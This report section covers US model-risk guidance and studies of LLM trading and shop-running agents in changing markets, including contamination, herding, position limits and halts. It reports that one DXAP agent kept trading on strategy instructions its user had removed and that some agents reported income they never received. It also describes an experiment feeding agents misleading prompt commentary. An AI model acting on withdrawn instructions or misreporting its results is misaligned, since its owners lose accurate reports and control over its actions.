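A bank normally validates a model before using it, but the American regulators accept that it may urgently need the model sooner. In that case, they recommend telling the people affected about the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. In a shock, a lender could use this exception to bring in a refitted model within weeks, whereas American Express spent about six months testing its new one.

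The other is the definition of a model, which leaves out fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank replaces its credit model with a rule such as "refuse anyone with less than three years of credit history", the rule could fall outside the guidance even while it decides thousands of applications. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves. A bank would be sensible to test the rule on past loans as carefully as the model it replaces, since a crude rule can also refuse people who would have repaid.

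The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, because these systems are new and changing quickly. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems before considering further measures.

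## Tests of autonomous agents in changing markets, and which earlier lessons apply to them

The American regulators left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance, but people already give agents money to trade with. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each one. For 21 days from 26 February 2026, users of the platform DX Terminal Pro funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency. The language model Qwen3-235B ran every account, deciding about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of the accounts made a profit and that the median account returned about half of what its owner had put in. A 2.3% fee on every trade and a rule that regularly eliminated the weakest token probably explain some of the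 losses.

The same laboratory opened a second platform, DXAP, in June 2026. Its users set up their own agents, most with simulated money and a few with real money. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human intervention.

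### How an agent differs from a scoring model

An agent makes commitments in sequence, whereas a credit model has no further part in a loan after scoring the applicant. Money the agent spends on Monday isn't available on Tuesday, so an early mistake also limits what the agent can do later.

An agent also alters the data it later receives. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates an online shop for 365 days. A price change affects demand from the next hour, but order outcomes arrive later. If sales drop after the agent raises a price, it can't tell directly whether the price or a weaker economy is responsible. Lenders face the same feedback when their interest rates cause some of the defaults they predict, but a shop agent's decisions can affect its data within a day.

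Finally, an agent can change its plan without anyone asking, or keep following a plan that its user has dropped. DXAP's agents could set their own triggers for when to act next. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy instructions that were no longer in its settings, and it was still citing those instructions three weeks later.

### How much an agent can commit before its first result

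These differences matter most when results are slow. In an invented example, an agent buys 100 homes a day at $300,000 each, which is close to Zillow's pace in the summer of 2021, and each home takes 90 days to resell. A shock then makes every offer 5% too high. Before the first resale, the agent has spent

100 × $300,000 × 90 = $2.7 billion

and 5% of that is $135 million. In general,

loss before the first result = purchases per day × price × days to the first result × error

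An alarm based on resale prices can't reduce this sum, because the company has already overpaid by $135 million when the first homes resell. Even an alarm that detects the error that day is too late. If individual homes typically sell for 10% more or less than a correct valuation, the average of the first day's 100 resales is accurate to about 1 percentage point (10% divided by the square root of 100), so an error of 5% is obvious immediately.

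A limit on outstanding commitments does reduce it. Let K be the most that the agent may have tied up in unsold homes, and e the share by which it overpays. Each unsold home carries a hidden loss of e times its price, and the prices add up to no more than K, so

hidden loss ≤ e × K

however long the resales take. With K at $600 million, the agent has to stop buying after 20 days and the hidden loss is $30 million. The company doesn't need to know that anything is wrong, because the limit depends only on what the agent has bought, which the company knows immediately. To choose K, it can divide the loss it could survive by the largest error it considers plausible. If it could survive a loss of $60 million and fears an error of 10%, K is $600 million.

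The limit has to stay in place until someone has checked the first resales, because otherwise each sale frees up money for another overpriced purchase. But the limit is expensive if the model prices homes correctly. If the company holds each home for 90 days, a $600 million limit allows about 22 purchases a day instead of 100. If a correctly priced home earns $6,000, the company gives up about $470,000 of profit a day. The company could start with a low limit and raise it as resales confirm the prices.

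### Trading tests in rising and falling markets

The longest test of trading agents is FINSABER, described in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It replays US share prices, news and company filings from 2004 to 2024, and includes companies that later left the stock exchange. Li and colleagues tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares in the six months from October 2022. In the rerun, FinMem gained 5% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Someone who held the shares throughout would have lost 20%, so FinMem still did better than that, but by much less than its developers had reported.

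The advantage disappeared over the longer period. On shares drawn at random from the S&P 500, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. Li and colleagues then sorted the years by how the index performed. The table gives each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of cash, divided by how much the return fluctuates.

| | Years when the index rose 20% or more | Years when it fell 20% or more |
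|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

One study concludes that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The conclusion about falling markets rests on very little evidence, because 2008 appears to be the only year in the sample with a fall of at least 20%. The loss in 2022 was slightly too small to meet that threshold.

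In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) later tested newer models more carefully by replaying three periods with 56 large US companies. The agents made decisions once a week without seeing company names or dates, and received only headlines already published at that point in the replay. The table shows average returns.

| | 2 January to 11 November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
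| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models lost less than the index fund in 2022, but only because they kept more than half their money in cash on average. None of Wang's 91 runs showed a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. Part of the trend-following rule's huge gain in 2020 came from hindsight, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today. But the agents traded the same list and gained far less.

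The agents' poor timing is clearest in the 2020 crash. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. Renaissance's funds made a similar mistake that year.

The returns don't support a ranking of the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Wang's models were also small or mid-sized. Barton and colleagues compared more capable ones, including Claude Fable 5, on 416 market situations recorded over seven days, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. A week is too short to show how they would handle a shock.

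In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models trading shares in large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, and reached much the same conclusion as Wang. The returns came mostly from exposure to the market and to common investment styles. After accounting for that exposure, one model's choice of shares had roughly no effect and the other nine models' choices lost money.

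The trading agents in DXAP typically borrowed as much, relative to their own stake, in volatile markets as in calm ones. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much prices had been moving. The median position was five times the agent's stake in every group, although typical hourly moves were 5.7 times as large in the most volatile group as in the calmest. A position that size would lose the whole stake if the price moved about 20% in the wrong direction. If hourly moves are independent, a 20% move is about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group and just over twice one in the most volatile. The platform had to close 0.7% of positions by force in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. The agents mostly followed a risk setting that users had chosen in advance, and nothing in the system lowered it when the market changed.

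### Tests in simulated shops

Shop simulations are closer to the house-buying example, because inventory ties up money and results arrive late. *Business Arena* (2026) attributes their difficulty to the combination of delayed feedback, decisions that affect one another, and a world that keeps changing whether or not the agent acts.

In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven language models each ran a supermarket for 180 simulated days, setting prices, ordering stock and choosing suppliers while outside events affected demand. Only a few models kept the supermarket in business to the end. Even the best finished far behind a reference strategy, though that strategy had access to hidden information. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models gathering too little evidence, reasoning superficially and not keeping to a consistent long-term policy.

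*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests agents over a simulated year with natural disasters and supply shocks, based on records from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. The strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, improved as the year went on, so some agents can apparently learn from experience despite changing conditions. But an overall score doesn't show how much of that improvement came after a shock. A more informative test would run the same model through the same year with and without the disaster.

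### Why replays of 2008 and 2020 are contaminated

A credit model fitted to data up to 2006 contains no information about 2008, but a language model trained in 2025 has processed thousands of accounts of how the financial crisis and the pandemic ended. Hiding later prices from the language model during a test doesn't remove that information.

Wang measured this directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates inside its training period, but made much larger errors for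 later dates.

Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem. *HindsightBench* (2026) cites a study in which models told to do this still performed very differently from models that had no knowledge of later events. It also cites an audit of five trading agents whose Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on periods after their training data ended. Wang cautions that such a drop doesn't by itself show how much of the earlier performance came from memory rather than skill. Markets may also have become harder in the later period.

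Hiding names and dates works better. Zhu and colleagues found that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, would trade when given company names but no prices, and stopped when they replaced the names with codes. They then asked ten models to identify the disguised companies and dates, and the best succeeded in 1.5% of cases. But a model might still recognise a famous crash from the price movements, such as the fall of US shares by a third in 23 trading days in 2020.

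Agents don't always profit from remembering the period they are tested on. When Wang revealed the real names, the agents held more shares but didn't choose better ones. The models also sold near the bottom in March 2020, even if they recognised the period. Poor results in a contaminated replay therefore still count as evidence, because any leaked knowledge should have helped. Good results may have come from memory, so they don't count.

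Only periods after the end of an agent's training data can show whether it can cope with a shock. That date can be hard to establish. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's detailed knowledge may end months before the date its developer gives. In Wang's test, all of 2026 came after the training data of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B ended, and all three models earned less than the index fund. But the fund never fell more than 8.9% from a peak in that period. No current model has been tested on a crash like 2008 or 2020 that happened after its training data ended. Live contests avoid contamination, but they can test an agent in a crash only if one happens, and nobody can repeat the same conditions for a newer model. Simulations with invented shocks are the other option, provided they behave enough like the real world.

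### How alike agents on shared models behave

Financial authorities worry more about many agents making the same trade than about a single bad agent. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, devoted *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) to AI. One of its concerns was that many firms might rely on a few models, according to Banks.am's *Bank of England highlights AI’s potential threats to financial stability* (2025). In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, had raised concerns about the concentration of suppliers and the risk of correlated trading.

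Later warnings are more specific to agents. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden thinks trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison, and that they may need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The committee examined the same danger in November 2026, including agents at different institutions that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). These are judgements about what could happen, and the Bank is still working with authorities abroad on simulations of how agents might make a crisis worse (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*).

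Several experiments have measured the similarity. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, and they tended to get the same ones wrong. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.68, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4. As a group they were right 68% of the time, no better than one agent alone.

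Using different models may help less than expected. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its fair value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more alike they behaved, and it made no measurable difference whether the same company had developed both. Averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of the variance in this remaining behaviour. The link to capability is only suggestive because the study tested just seven models.

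Agents that behaved alike did no harm when they had accurate information. In a simulated market, a share's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed these changes more closely when more of the traders were language models. Ross and colleagues then added commentary to every agent's prompt claiming that the fair value shown was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random. This was a harsh test because all eight comments agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower figure, while real news is rarely so unanimous.

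Even when a market uses several models, one of them can also come to place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they rewrote a layoff announcement to include explanations, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the 15 agents together switched from net selling to net buying. A regulator who counted the models in use would have seen no change. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

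DX Terminal Pro provides a record from a real market. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. All the agents used the same model, so there is no group with a mix of models to compare them with, and human buyers also rush into such tokens. Nearly all trading took place in five-minute periods that contained both purchases and sales, so the agents' behaviour was far from identical.

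The best contrary evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), which repeated a classic laboratory experiment on herding and found that language models imitated other traders less than financial professionals had. Agents can still make the same trade without copying anyone if they process the same news in the same way, so this finding is compatible with evidence that they trade alike.

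### Whether an agent can use the news

An agent may still have an advantage over a fixed model, because a language model can process an announcement on the day it appears. News of the March 2020 lockdowns came before any drift alarm, but a credit scorecard has no input for news reports. Ross and colleagues' simulated market offers some support, since the agents quickly moved the price towards each new fair value. But the simulation showed them that value, which they would have to estimate from real news.

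Wang tested the idea by removing the headlines. From the peak to the low of the 2020 crash, agents with headlines lost 16.6% and agents without them lost 15.9%, a difference well within chance. Bad news about a company also didn't make the agents more likely to sell its shares. They sold 31.4% of their holdings in companies with bad news, and 31.2% when Wang hid the news, presumably because falling prices led to the same decision. Over all three periods, removing the headlines made the worst five-day loss 0.8 percentage points larger. Giving the agents another company's headlines had no measurable effect on that loss, so the protection doesn't seem to have come from the headlines' content.

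News may be more useful to agents than Wang's test suggests. The feed contained headlines that named the 56 companies, so the agents might not have seen a lockdown announcement. They also made decisions only once a week, and the comparison for the crash used only two models and six pairs of runs. A fairer test would give an agent general news every day during a shock that began after its training. The misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' experiment also shows a risk of relying on news, which a fixed model that doesn't use news avoids.

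### Which earlier practices carry over

A language model's weights don't change while it trades, so the closest thing to a training window is the history in the agent's prompt and the notes it saves. Shortening that history after a shock would be analogous to what Instacart did with its training data, but none of the trading or shop tests compared long and short memories during a shock. On DXAP, agents that saved notes more often made less money, though losses may have prompted the note-taking. When agents tried to condense their notes, the notes got longer 40% of the time. But the supermarket agents failed partly because they lacked a consistent policy, and deleting their notes could make that worse. A more cautious step is to give each note an expiry date, so that agents can't keep trading on an old instruction for weeks.

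The case for drift alarms also rests mostly on analogy. Barton and colleagues tested a related check, which screens each order after the agent writes it but before it goes through. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 positions that the platform later had to close by force, compared with 57 for a simpler check. About one in nine flagged orders was a real problem. The check found no useful warning before the agent wrote the order, and nobody has tested it across a change in market conditions. Any alarm should use the broker's records, because some DXAP agents reported income they never received.

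For an agent, the closest equivalent of an overlay is an extra instruction from an expert. Tests show that agents follow only some instructions. When DXAP users named a level of borrowing in their strategy, the agents kept close to it. But requiring agents to calculate how far the price could move before they lost their stake didn't change the size of their positions, and agents that did the calculation lost their stake more often than agents that didn't. An instruction that specifies the action is therefore more promising than one that asks for caution. No test has checked whether an expert's correction would improve an agent's decisions in a shock. The case that it would rests on evidence from banks, which is mixed.

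Tests of agents support limits more than any other earlier lesson. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 18 percentage points on average and was smaller in all six comparisons. The rule raised the return by 24 points in 2022 but lowered it by 25 points in 2020, when prices recovered, so it reduced risk without improving the agent's judgement. In *TrustTrade* (2026), agents that could invest all their money also earned more but suffered larger falls than agents that could invest only part of it.

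Limits are safer in the software that places the orders than in the prompt. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing every DXAP position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, which wasn't enough to make the agents profitable. Software limits can still fail for ordinary technical reasons, as when a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders in one 48-hour period. Wang's 8% stop-loss, which was only an instruction in the prompt, had no measurable effect on returns or on the largest fall. For agents that buy houses or inventory, the case for limiting outstanding commitments is still based on arithmetic. The shop simulations could test it by running the same agent with and without a ceiling on unsold goods.

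The case for halting an agent rests almost entirely on analogy. The closest evidence is the behaviour of Wang's agents in 2020, which sold most of their shares during the crash and missed much of the recovery, as some funds did in August 2007. That is a reason to design a halt that blocks new commitments and leaves existing ones for a person to review. If many agents have the same threshold, a halt that sells everything could also set off the chain of sales that regulators fear. Someone also has to decide in advance who may restart the agent and on what evidence, because when resale takes 90 days, the first results from the new conditions may be three months away.
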